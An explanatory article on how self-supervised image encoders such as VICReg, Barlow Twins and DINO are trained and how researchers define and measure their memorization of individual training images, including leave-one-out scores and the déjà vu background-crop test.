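# Memorization of individual training images in self-supervised image encoders

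## How self-supervised image encoders are trained

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists, which other programs can use to sort photographs into categories, outline objects or estimate depth. A self-supervised encoder learns to do this from pictures without human descriptions of what they show. Since 2023, researchers have found that some of these encoders also retain information about particular training pictures beyond what similar pictures share. This effect, called memorization, results from how the encoders learn.

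Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Its makers gathered pictures from Flickr and other search engines and had crowdworkers check them, as described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The full collection held 14,197,122 pictures in August 2014, but the name usually means the subset for an annual recognition contest, which has about 1.3 million training pictures, 1,000 categories of object and one label per picture. According to *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023), around 150,000 of those training pictures also come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn tightly around the labelled object. Self-supervised training ignores the labels, and researchers use them only to evaluate the finished encoder.

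### Views, backbone and projector

Training relies on knowing that two altered copies of a photograph, called views, came from the same photograph, so it needs no labels. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) makes each view by cropping a random part of the picture and resizing it to 224 by 224 pixels. It then applies each of several other changes with some probability: flipping the crop left to right, shifting its colours, turning it grey, blurring it and solarizing it (inverting its bright tones). Training pushes the network to give both views of a picture similar outputs. To do so, the network has to discard what the alterations changed, such as the tint, and keep what survived them, which is often the content of the scene.

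The alterations need to be fairly strong. Crops of one picture tend to have similar colour distributions, and Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* that colour histograms alone are enough to tell pictures apart. A network could therefore match crops by colour and learn nothing about objects. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues combine cropping with strong colour distortion.

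The network has two parts, a backbone and a projector. A common choice of backbone is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 23 million parameters that outputs 2,048 numbers per image. The projector takes the backbone's output and passes it through a few more layers, and its own output is used to compute the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In Barlow Twins, the projector has three layers of 8,192 units each. Zbontar and colleagues call the backbone's output the "representation" and the projector's output the "embedding", a useful distinction because the two can hold different information. Other papers call the projector a "projection head" or an "expander". Researchers usually keep the backbone and discard the projector after training, because the projector serves the task of matching views, which is not what they want the encoder for.

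### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

A linear probe is a simple test of how good a backbone is. Researchers freeze the backbone, compute representations for labelled pictures, and train a single linear layer to predict the labels from those representations. They then judge the representations by the probe's accuracy on pictures outside the training set. A linear layer can do little more than weight and add up the numbers it receives, so high accuracy means that the backbone has already separated the categories.

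Nearest-neighbour classification skips even that small amount of training. The researcher stores the representations of a set of labelled pictures, computes the representation of a new picture, finds the *k* stored representations closest to it, and chooses a label by a vote among their labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) favour this method as a check in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* because linear-probe results vary with settings such as the learning rate. They found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs.

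### The VICReg loss

If training required only that two views of an image match, a network could succeed by producing the same output for every image, but that output would be useless. This failure is called collapse, and training methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

VICReg does so explicitly. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, take a batch of $n$ pictures, make two views of each, and pass them through backbone and projector to get two sets of embeddings, $Z$ and $Z'$, each embedding having $d$ entries. The loss has three terms. The invariance term is the mean squared distance between the two embeddings of each picture:

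$$s(Z,Z') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i - z'_i\rVert^2$$

The variance term looks at one entry at a time, across the batch. If the standard deviation of entry $j$ falls below 1, the shortfall adds to the loss:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\left(0,\; 1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^{j})+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $z^j$ is the $j$-th entry of every embedding in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant (0.0001) for numerical stability. The covariance term takes the covariance matrix $C(Z)$ of the entries and adds up the squares of everything off its diagonal:

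$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}\left[C(Z)\right]_{i,j}^{2}$$

With the weights that Bardes and colleagues chose for ImageNet, the whole loss is

$$\ell(Z,Z') = 25\,s(Z,Z') + 25\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + 1\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

The invariance term keeps the embeddings of different views of the same image similar. The variance term prevents collapse, in which every image gets the same embedding. The covariance term prevents a subtler failure that the variance term allows, in which the embedding's 8,192 entries all vary but vary together, so they carry only as much information as a few entries could.

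Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, trained small encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. A linear probe reached 89.6% accuracy when the variance term had its default weight, but only 18.8% when the term was removed, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

### Barlow Twins and DINO

VICReg borrowed its covariance term from Barlow Twins, which compares the two sets of embeddings through a table of correlations. Take entry $i$ of the embeddings of the first views and entry $j$ of those of the second views, both shifted to average zero over the batch, and correlate them across the pictures $b$ in the batch:

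$$\mathcal{C}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z^{A}_{b,i}\,z^{B}_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^{A}_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^{B}_{b,j})^2}}$$

The loss pushes this table towards ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1-\mathcal{C}_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{C}_{ij}^2$$

A one on the diagonal means that an entry rises and falls in the same way for both views, and a zero off the diagonal means that two different entries do not duplicate each other. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.005, which is small but applies to about 67 million off-diagonal terms, compared with 8,192 on the diagonal. Zbontar and colleagues also tried each half of the loss alone. Their baseline, which uses both halves, reached 71.4% accuracy on an ImageNet linear probe. The diagonal half alone reached 57.3%, and the off-diagonal half alone reached 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000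 categories.

DINO trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output that another network, the teacher, gives for a different view of the same image. Both have the same architecture. In the best-known version, the backbone is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Only the student is trained directly. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training.

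Each network's raw output $g(x)$ has $K$ entries, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

$$P_s(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp\left(g_s(x)^{(i)}/\tau_s\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(g_s(x)^{(k)}/\tau_s\right)},\qquad P_t(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp\left((g_t(x)^{(i)}-c^{(i)})/\tau_t\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((g_t(x)^{(k)}-c^{(k)})/\tau_t\right)}$$

The $K$ entries work like categories, except that nobody has defined them. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, summed over pairs of different views:

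$$\sum_{x\in\{x_1^g,\,x_2^g\}}\;\sum_{x'\in V,\;x'\neq x} -\sum_{i=1}^{K}P_t(x)^{(i)}\log P_s(x')^{(i)}$$

The teacher receives only the two "global" views $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$, crops that typically cover more than half of the image. The student receives every view in $V$, including several small local crops, so it has to predict the teacher's output for a global view from a small crop.

Two operations on the teacher's output, centering and sharpening, prevent collapse. Centering subtracts $c$, a running average of the teacher's outputs, so that no single entry can dominate for every image. Centering alone would push the output towards equal probabilities for all entries. Sharpening has the opposite effect. It uses a low teacher temperature $\tau_t$ (0.04 rising to 0.07, against 0.1 for the student) to concentrate the probability on a few entries. Caron and colleagues found that the two operations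 together are enough, given the slow-moving teacher.

### Other training methods

SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a network to produce similar outputs for the two views of a picture and different outputs for views of other pictures in the batch. BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*) drops the comparison with other pictures. Its network, with an extra predictor on top, learns to predict the output that a slow-moving average of itself produces for another view. The masked autoencoder, or MAE (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*), hides about 75% of a picture's patches and trains the encoder, together with a small decoder, to fill in the missing pixels. The decoder, like the projector, is discarded after training.

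The scores below are ImageNet accuracies for ResNet-50 backbones. The VICReg figure comes from Bardes and colleagues, and the others come from the comparison by Caron and colleagues.

| Training method | What prevents collapse | Linear probe (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Pushing different pictures apart | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Barlow Twins | Normalizing and decorrelating the entries | 73.2 | 66.0 |
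| VICReg | Variance and covariance terms | 73.2 | – |
| BYOL | Predictor and slow-moving target | 74.4 | 64.8 |
| DINO | Centering, sharpening, slow-moving teacher | 75.3 | 67.5 |
| Training with labels | Not needed | 79.3 | 79.3 |

### Alignment

The losses look quite different on paper, but all of them reward an encoder for treating the views of one picture alike. Alignment measures how far it does so. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, defined it as an expected distance between matching pairs over a whole dataset. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, use a version for a single picture $x$:

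$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,x''\sim \mathrm{Aug}(x)}\left[d\left(f(x'),f(x'')\right)\right]$$

Alignment for an image $x$ is measured as the distance $d$ between the encoder $f$'s representations of two random views of $x$, averaged over many draws. A small value means close alignment. The measure applies to the backbone's output whatever the training loss was, and it extends to masked autoencoders if differently masked copies of an image count as its views.

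Alignment also helps explain how categories can emerge without labels. Two photographs of swans may yield crops that look nearly the same. Suppose training has brought the representation of each photograph within distance $c$ of the representation of that shared crop. By the triangle inequality, the representations of the two photographs then lie within $2c$ of each other, even though no label links them. Wang and colleagues use this argument to connect low alignment loss with good linear-probe accuracy. The argument applies only where the views of different pictures overlap.

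### Successors in use in 2026

The main memorization studies mostly use encoders of the kinds above, at sizes that are modest today. DINO's direct successor, *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, April 2023), kept DINO's loss, added a patch-level loss, and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 142 million selected images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, August 2025) went to 6.7 billion parameters and a main training set of 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Because patch-level quality decays in long training runs, it also added Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the model.

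Both training sets still include ImageNet, and 10% of DINOv3's training uses batches made up only of ImageNet pictures. At 4,096 pictures per batch and a million steps, training makes roughly 300 passes over ImageNet, compared with an average of about two over the rest of the data.

*HERO* (2026) applies the DINOv3 recipe to microscope images of tissue, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses DINOv3 as a strong general baseline for ultrasound. In *LeJEPA* (2025), Balestriero and LeCun replace VICReg's variance and covariance terms with a single regularizer and report 77.1% on an ImageNet linear probe with a large vision transformer.

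### Two crops of one picture

Random cropping does not depend on where the objects are. Meehan and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a black swan on a lake, where one crop may contain only water and another only the bird. The loss applies to this pair as it does to any other, so training pulls the two embeddings together.

General knowledge can help the network lower the loss. Many training pictures show water with ducks, pelicans or otters, so an embedding of water that is closer to those of water animals lowers the loss across all of them. But a patch of plain water gives no general clue that the bird is a swan, let alone a black one. To lower the loss further on this picture, the network has to detect some peculiarity of the patch, perhaps its ripples or its light, and associate it with this bird. None of the losses has a term that penalizes such an association, though some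 of them lead to higher scores on memorization tests than others. The network also has many chances to form it, since a standard VICReg run lasts 1,000 epochs and draws a fresh pair of crops from every picture in each one.

The terms that prevent collapse probably add to the pressure to memorize. They spread the embeddings out, so giving every lake the same vague "water animal" embedding raises the loss. In the extreme case, an encoder could map all views of each training picture to a separate point. The views would align perfectly and the embeddings would be well spread, but the encoder need not have learned anything that applies to new photographs. Real encoders are far from this extreme, since linear probes on them reach 70% or more on new pictures. But the losses still allow an encoder to learn what water birds have in common and also store a link between one patch of water and one swan.

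## What it means for an encoder to memorize an image

An encoder learns something from every training image, so a definition of memorization has to separate what it retained about one image from what it could have learned from the others. The usual approach is to compare the encoder under test, called the target model, with one that was not trained on that image. The image is memorized if the target model contains information about it that can't be obtained from the other model.

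### The leave-one-out definition

The comparison comes from work on classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to predict the label. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave it a formula. Let $S$ be a training set of pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the same set without picture $i$. The training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ involves random choices, so it could produce many different models from the same set. Let $p_i(S)$ be the probability that a model trained on $S$ gives picture $i$ its label $y_i$, and let $p_i(S^{\setminus i})$ be the same probability for a model trained without that picture. The memorization score of picture $i$ is

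$$\mathrm{mem}_i = p_i(S) - p_i(S^{\setminus i})$$

Suppose 95% of the models trained on the full set label a photograph correctly, but only 20% of those trained without that photograph do. The photograph scores 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. An easy picture scores near 0 because models that never saw it also get it right. A picture that every model gets wrong also scores 0 because training on it didn't help.

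Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that calculating the score exactly for 50,000 pictures would require millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 ImageNet classifiers, each on a random 70% of the pictures. For every picture, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more. Researchers still use the definition but need shortcuts to apply it. For example, *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image classifiers in scientific fields, scores only the hardest 5% of training samples.

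### Why the formula needs labels

Feldman's formula compares a model's answer with a correct one, $y_i$. A self-supervised encoder outputs a representation, and a photograph of a swan has no correct representation. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the definition does not carry over. Adding a linear probe and scoring its labels for whole pictures would not help much, because a good encoder's representation of a clearly visible swan reveals the swan whether or not the encoder trained on that photograph.

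The comparison between training with and without an example can still be used, as long as there is some other measure of performance. For language models, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used the share of a document's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, studied models that assign probabilities to pictures. Their score is the change in log-probability:

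$$M^{\mathrm{LOO}} = \log P_{\mathcal{A}}(x_i\mid D) - \log P_{\mathcal{A}}(x_i\mid D^{\setminus i})$$

A score of 10 means that training on the picture made it $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely under the model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a similar score for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

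An image encoder doesn't predict words or assign probabilities to images, so researchers have to measure memorization in other ways. Wang and colleagues' SSLMem compares how closely the encoder's representations of different views of an image align. Meehan and colleagues examine what one part of an image reveals about another.

### Memorization and correlation

Meehan and colleagues give two definitions in words. Under one, an encoder shows "déjà vu memorization" if it retains information so specific to a training image that someone with one part of the image can recover details missing from that part, such as the kind of object or its colour, shape or position. The recovery must also go beyond what correlations in the data distribution allow.

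That last condition matters a great deal. Basketball courts often appear with basketballs, so an encoder can connect a court with a ball without storing anything about a particular game. This is a dataset-level correlation. For the photograph of a black swan on a lake, Meehan and colleagues write the chance of guessing the bird by correlation as

$$p_{\text{corr}} = \Pr_{A\sim\mathcal{P}}\left(\text{object}(A)=\text{black swan}\mid \text{crop}(A)=\text{water}\right)$$

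where $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution that the training pictures come from. If black swans were the only water animals in $\mathcal{P}$, naming one from a patch of water would be no evidence of memorization.

Their other definition separates memorization from correlation. An association between two parts of a training image is due to correlation if other encoders, trained on similar data without that image, would probably make it too. Otherwise it is due to memorization. Feldman's comparison is similar but concerns a label rather than an association. Meehan and colleagues note that the same idea underlies differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the likely results of a computation.

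The recovery definition compares the encoder with the data distribution, while the definition of correlation compares it with other encoders. These baselines differ only because encoders learn the correlations in the distribution imperfectly.

### The déjà vu and stability definitions

*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025; first presented at NeurIPS 2024) formally defines each baseline. It splits an image into a visible part $v$, such as a background crop, and a hidden fact $t$, such as the name of the main object. The distribution gives each possible object a probability $\mu(t\mid v)$. A predictor $h$ names an object from the encoder's representation of $v$. Let $f_D$ be the encoder trained on the set $D$, and $f_{D\setminus z}$ the encoder trained on $D$ without image $z$.

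Under the déjà vu definition, $z$ is memorized if the encoder leads to the right answer and the best guess from the distribution is wrong:

$$h(f_D,v)=t \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_{t'}\mu(t'\mid v)\neq t$$

Under the stability definition, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues adapt from Feldman, $z$ is memorized if the encoder leads to the right answer and an encoder trained without $z$ does not:

$$h(f_D,v)=t \quad\text{and}\quad h(f_{D\setminus z},v)\neq t$$

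Both definitions require only that some suitable predictor $h$ exists, which is too permissive if taken literally. A predictor that always outputs "black swan" would make a photograph of a black swan count as déjà vu memorized whenever the best guess was another animal. The definitions are useful only if $h$ is fixed in advance. The tests do this by using a vote among the crop's nearest neighbours in a public set of labelled images.

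Random choices in training can make two encoders trained on identical data give different results for the same crop. The stability definition compares single encoders, so it can count this noise as memorization. Feldman's definition uses probabilities, which average out the noise.

The déjà vu definition depends on $\mu$, which nobody knows, and on how finely one describes $v$. For example, the best guess may be a mallard if $v$ is just "calm water", but a swan if $v$ includes enough detail to identify a particular pond where a swan lives. In practice, the guess comes from a reference model that has not trained on the image, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues acknowledge that this guess may be a poor approximation of the best one.

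### An example where the definitions disagree

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50% of all photographs with a certain kind of calm water show a mallard, 20% a black swan, 20% a pelican and 10% an otter. The best guess from the water is a mallard. In an encoder's training set, however, black swans happen to appear in far more than 20% of such photographs. Two training photographs, one of a black swan and one of a mallard, provide background crops of plain water. For each crop, the predictor takes a vote among its 100 nearest neighbours in the public set.

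| | Mallard | Black swan | Pelican | Otter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution (%) | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | Mallard |
| Swan photograph, encoder trained with it (votes) | 25 | 50 | 15 | 10 | Black swan |
| Swan photograph, encoder trained without it (votes) | 30 | 42 | 18 | 10 | Black swan |
| Mallard photograph, encoder trained with it (votes) | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 | Mallard |
| Mallard photograph, encoder trained without it (votes) | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Black swan |

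The swan photograph is memorized under the déjà vu definition, because the label inferred using the encoder is "black swan", while the best guess is "mallard". It is not memorized under the stability definition, because the encoder would still have learned to associate such water with swans from the other swan photographs.

The mallard photograph gives the opposite results. The best guess is already right, so the déjà vu definition excludes it. But without this photograph, the surplus of swans wins the vote and the encoder gets the answer wrong, so the photograph is memorized under the stability definition. The stability definition gives the better answer in both cases if the question is whether training on one particular picture affected the encoder.

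### Are the two rates close?

Kokhlikyan and colleagues accept that the definitions can disagree about individual images, but argue that the two rates (the share of training images memorized under each definition) are close for models that generalize well. They reason that the déjà vu rate is at most the predictor's generalization error, which is its error rate on new images, and that the stability rate is "by definition" the leave-one-out error. Learning theory predicts that these two errors are close.

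On average over training sets, the déjà vu rate cannot exceed the generalization error, though it may be far below it. An image can be déjà vu memorized only if the best guess is wrong. The best guess is wrong equally often, on average, for training images and new ones, and no predictor is wrong less often on new images.

The claim about the stability rate is wrong, because the leave-one-out error is only an upper bound on it too. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, the work that Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite, define the leave-one-out error as

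$$R_{\text{loo}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\left(A_{S^{\setminus i}},z_i\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This counts every mistake by a model trained without the example, even if the full model makes a mistake there too. The stability rate leaves those shared mistakes out:

$$R_{\text{loo}} = \text{stability rate} + \text{share of images wrong both with and without training on them}$$

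For a classifier that fits nearly all its training labels, the last term is close to zero. Naming a hidden object from its background is much harder. Suppose an encoder leads to the right name for 30% of its training images, but for only 15% when each image is left out of training. The leave-one-out error is then 85%, but the stability rate cannot exceed 30%.

The prediction from learning theory also comes with a condition. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that, averaged over training sets, the leave-one-out error equals the generalization error of models trained on one example fewer. For the squared difference between the two errors on the same training set, they prove the bound

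$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[(R-R_{\text{loo}})^2\right] \le \frac{M^2}{2m} + 3M\,\mathbb{E}_{S,z}\left[\left|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}},z)\right|\right]$$

where $R$ is the generalization error and $M$ is the largest possible loss, here 1. The first term shrinks as the training set grows. The second is small only if removing one training example rarely changes the result for a new example $z$. That is plausible for an encoder trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures, but it is an assumption. It is also compatible with heavy memorization, which concerns the result for the removed example itself.

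Even if the two errors are equal, the rates need not be close, because each error is only an upper limit on the corresponding rate. In the example with 30% and 15%, the stability rate is 15% if leaving out an image never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The déjà vu rate could still be only 2% if, out of every 100 images, the encoder gets 30 right and the best guess is also right for 28 of those.

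It would be enough for "generalizing well" to have a stronger meaning, that for most images, the encoder trained without the image leads to the same answer as the best guess. The two definitions agree about every such image, so their rates can differ by no more than the share of images where those answers differ.

There is reason to doubt that reference models all match the best guess. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared six reference models for guessing ImageNet objects from backgrounds, and the models agreed on only about 40% of samples. If they all matched the best guess, they would agree with one another. The two definitions may still give similar rates, since disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out, but this has to be measured. Even similar rates would not mean that the same images meet both definitions.

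### Overfitting and the train-test gap

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Feldman showed that a classifier's average memorization score, taken over many possible training sets, equals its error on new examples when it is trained on one fewer example, minus its error on training examples. A large gap between the two errors therefore means that the classifier has memorized many labels.

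For self-supervised encoders, researchers usually measure the gap between training and test accuracy with a linear probe on whole pictures, but this gap may not reveal memorization. Meehan and colleagues trained VICReg on 300,000 ImageNet pictures and tracked the déjà vu score, which is the target model's accuracy at naming hidden objects from background crops minus the reference model's. The score rose from under 10% to over 30% between 250 and 1,000 epochs, while the probe's gap changed by only a few percent. When they enlarged the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures in another experiment, the score stayed about the same, but the probe's gap fell by more than half.

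These results are consistent with Feldman's, which concern memorization and the gap on the same task. A stored link between a swan and its water matters much more when only the water is visible, since a probe can recognize a fully visible swan without it.

A gap is also an average, so it can be small even when a few images are strongly memorized. Van den Burg and Williams describe overfitting as a global property of a model and memorization as a local one. An image generator may model most of its data well but, in a region with few training images, concentrate its probability around one of them. They found that this can happen early in training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* likewise reports that held-out loss is not enough to detect memorization in diffusion models.

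### Verbatim reproduction

Memorization in language models often means that the model can output a passage of its training text word for word. An image encoder outputs representations, not pictures, so it cannot reproduce a training image in this way. But if its representation of the plain water in a training photograph reveals that the photograph also shows a black swan, the encoder has retained something about that photograph, even though nobody has recovered any of the bird's pixels. Meehan and colleagues turn representations into pictures using a separate generator trained on public images, and the results approximate the training photographs.

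A model can also reproduce text that has a low leave-one-out score. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of a news collection. Two notices about new stock options, almost identical except for the company and the figures, each scored about 0.036, while an old announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Removing one notice has little effect because the collection contains many others like it. A low score makes sense for a common template, but a private photograph that appears twice in the training data also gets a low score.

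### Near-duplicate images

Suppose the training set contains the swan photograph twice, once slightly cropped. If researchers remove one copy, the encoder can still learn the link between water and swan from the other. Each copy therefore scores close to zero and is not memorized under the stability definition, even though the encoder has stored details of a single scene. Both copies are still memorized under the déjà vu definition, as long as the best guess from the water is still a mallard.

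Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect by calculating how much each training example $x_i$ helps with every other example $x_t$:

$$\mathcal{I}(x_i\Rightarrow x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x_i\notin D_j}\left[\mathcal{L}_{A_j}(x_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x_i\in D_j}\left[\mathcal{L}_{A_j}(x_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{A_j}(x_t)$ is the loss on $x_t$ of a model $A_j$ trained on the set $D_j$. An example's influence on itself, or self-influence, is a version of the leave-one-out score. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a small language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers, where some records had four near-duplicates. Unique records had an average self-influence of 1.410, compared with 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers in records with near-duplicates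 about five times as closely as those in unique records, by a standard measure of text overlap.

Researchers trained 1,000 image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found a picture with a self-influence of 0.6680. A second picture, visibly a near-duplicate, had an influence of 0.6681 on the first, so training on either one improved the classifiers' performance on the first picture by about the same amount. These classifiers were trained with labels, so the figures do not show how large the effect is in self-supervised encoders, but the reason for the effect applies to those encoders too.

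Training on random subsets reduces the problem, because some subsets leave out both copies. Suppose a classifier gets a duplicated picture right whenever it has trained on at least one copy, and never otherwise. Under the strict leave-one-out definition, each copy scores 0. With Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets, the other copy is missing about 30% of the time, so each scores about 0.3.

Suppose there are two copies of a picture of a swan, and the target and reference models train on separate sets of pictures. If both copies are in the target model's set, only that model has seen the scene, and the image can count as memorized. If one copy is in the reference model's set, both models may reveal the swan, and its link to the rest of the scene looks like a correlation rather than memorization.

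One remedy would be to remove all near-duplicates of an image together. Researchers would then have to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as near-duplicates, just as Meeus and colleagues' definition depends on a chosen distance threshold. Two frames taken a second apart clearly belong together, but ten visitors' photographs of the same swan on the same pond are harder to classify. If the group included every photograph of a swan on a pond, removing the group would make an ordinary correlation look like memorization.

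## Naming a hidden object from a crop of the background

If an encoder has stored a link between a patch of water and the swan beside it, the patch alone should be enough to identify the swan. Meehan and colleagues based a test on this idea in 2023. They take a picture that the target model trained on, cut out a piece of background without the main object, and use the target model's output for that piece to guess the object. They then guess again using a reference model they trained the same way on other pictures. If only the target model leads to the right answer, they count the picture as memorized.

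### Three sets of pictures

Meehan and colleagues divide ImageNet's training set into three sets that share no pictures. The target model trains on set A and the reference model trains on set B, with the same method and settings. The third set, called the public set, contains 500,000 labelled pictures that neither model trains on. In the main experiments, A and B contain 300,000 pictures each, and both models are VICReg encoders with a ResNet-101 backbone (a deeper version of ResNet-50), trained for 1,000 epochs.

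A and B come from the same source, so both models can learn the same correlations, but only the target model could have stored something about a particular picture in A. Meehan and colleagues also run the test on the pictures in B with the models' roles swapped, and average the two results. Otherwise, a target model that happened to be slightly better than its reference model might appear to have memorized its pictures.

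Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that this design withholds much of the data from the target model and requires a second encoder, which is impractical for internet-scale training sets. It also doesn't work for an encoder already trained on all of ImageNet, because no training images remain for the reference model.

### Cutting out the background

For each picture with bounding boxes, Meehan and colleagues take the largest rectangular crop that does not overlap any box. The crop must measure at least 100 by 100 pixels, which excludes pictures whose object nearly fills the frame. Their paper puts the number of training pictures with boxes at about 150,000 in the main text and 456,567 in an appendix. By either count, most of ImageNet's training pictures have no boxes and are not tested.

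A crop can still contain a clue, such as the object's shadow, but this does little harm because the reference model receives the same crop and can use the same clue.

Few image collections outside research have bounding boxes, so Meehan and colleagues tried using the lower left corner of each picture instead, since the main object is usually near the centre. The results followed roughly the same trends with training length and training set size, but the corner crops slightly underestimated memorization, probably because some corners include part of the object. In those cases, the reference model can also lead to the right answer, so a memorized picture is not counted as memorized.

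Even with corner crops, the test requires pictures with class labels from the same distribution as the training set. Wang and colleagues consider this the test's biggest limitation, because people use self-supervised training precisely when they have no labels. They also object that some training methods do not use cropping, and that tasks such as outlining objects or estimating depth have no single class per picture.

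### From a crop to a guess

A crop's embedding doesn't include a label, so Meehan and colleagues guess one using nearest-neighbour classification with the public set. They find the 100 public pictures whose embeddings in the target model are closest to the crop's in straight-line distance, and take the most common label among them as the guess. They repeat this with the reference model, using the same crop and public pictures, but its embeddings are different, so the nearest neighbours usually are too.

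The procedure works because training pulls together the embeddings of crops from the same photograph. If training pulled a patch of water towards the swan in its photograph, the patch's embedding is also close to those of other swans, including the ones in the public set. The main results use the projector's output, where the training loss applies this pull directly. The effect is much weaker in VICReg's backbone, the part that people usually keep after training.

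With 300 training pictures per category, the results were good for any number of neighbours between about 50 and 300. Meehan and colleagues chose 100 because their smallest training set had 100 pictures per category.

The vote also provides a measure of confidence. Let $p_y$ be the share of the 100 neighbours with label $y$. The confidence is the negative entropy of these shares:

$$\mathrm{conf} = \sum_y p_y \ln p_y$$

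Labels without votes add nothing to the sum. The confidence ranges from about −4.6, when all 100 neighbours have different labels, to 0, when they all have the same label. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct label.

A model can guess confidently without having memorized the picture. For example, both models should guess confidently from a crop that shows a basketball player. Wang and colleagues leave out the comparison with the reference model when they summarize the test as marking a picture as memorized if its neighbours' labels are highly consistent.

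### One picture through both models

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose set A contains a photograph of a lawn mower, and the background crop shows only grass.

| Label of the neighbours | Target model (votes) | Reference model (votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | 82 | 18 |
| Golf ball | 9 | 24 |
| Croquet ball | 5 | 22 |
| Hare | 4 | 20 |
| Soccer ball | 0 | 16 |
| **Guess** | Lawn mower | Golf ball |
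| **Entropy** | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| **Confidence** | −0.66 | −1.60 |

The target model's entropy is

$$-(0.82\ln 0.82 + 0.09\ln 0.09 + 0.05\ln 0.05 + 0.04\ln 0.04) \approx 0.66$$

The reference model's neighbours are all things that people photograph on grass, which is about all one can infer from a patch of lawn through correlation. Their votes are spread almost evenly, so the entropy is close to the maximum for five labels, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. Only the target model yields the label "lawn mower", so the picture counts as memorized.

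This verdict depends only on which label wins in each model, not on the margin. If seven of the reference model's votes moved from golf ball to lawn mower, lawn mower would win in that model too, with 25 votes against 22 for croquet ball. The picture would then no longer count as memorized, although the target model would still have 82 votes for lawn mower. With the actual reference votes, the picture would count as memorized even if the target model had only 25 votes for lawn mower, as long as every other label had fewer.

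### The déjà vu score

To compare encoders, Meehan and colleagues reduce the results to one number. Each model's guesses are ranked by that model's own confidence, and only the top $p$% count. The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DV}_p = \mathrm{acc}_A\left(T_A^{p}\right) - \mathrm{acc}_B\left(T_B^{p}\right)$$

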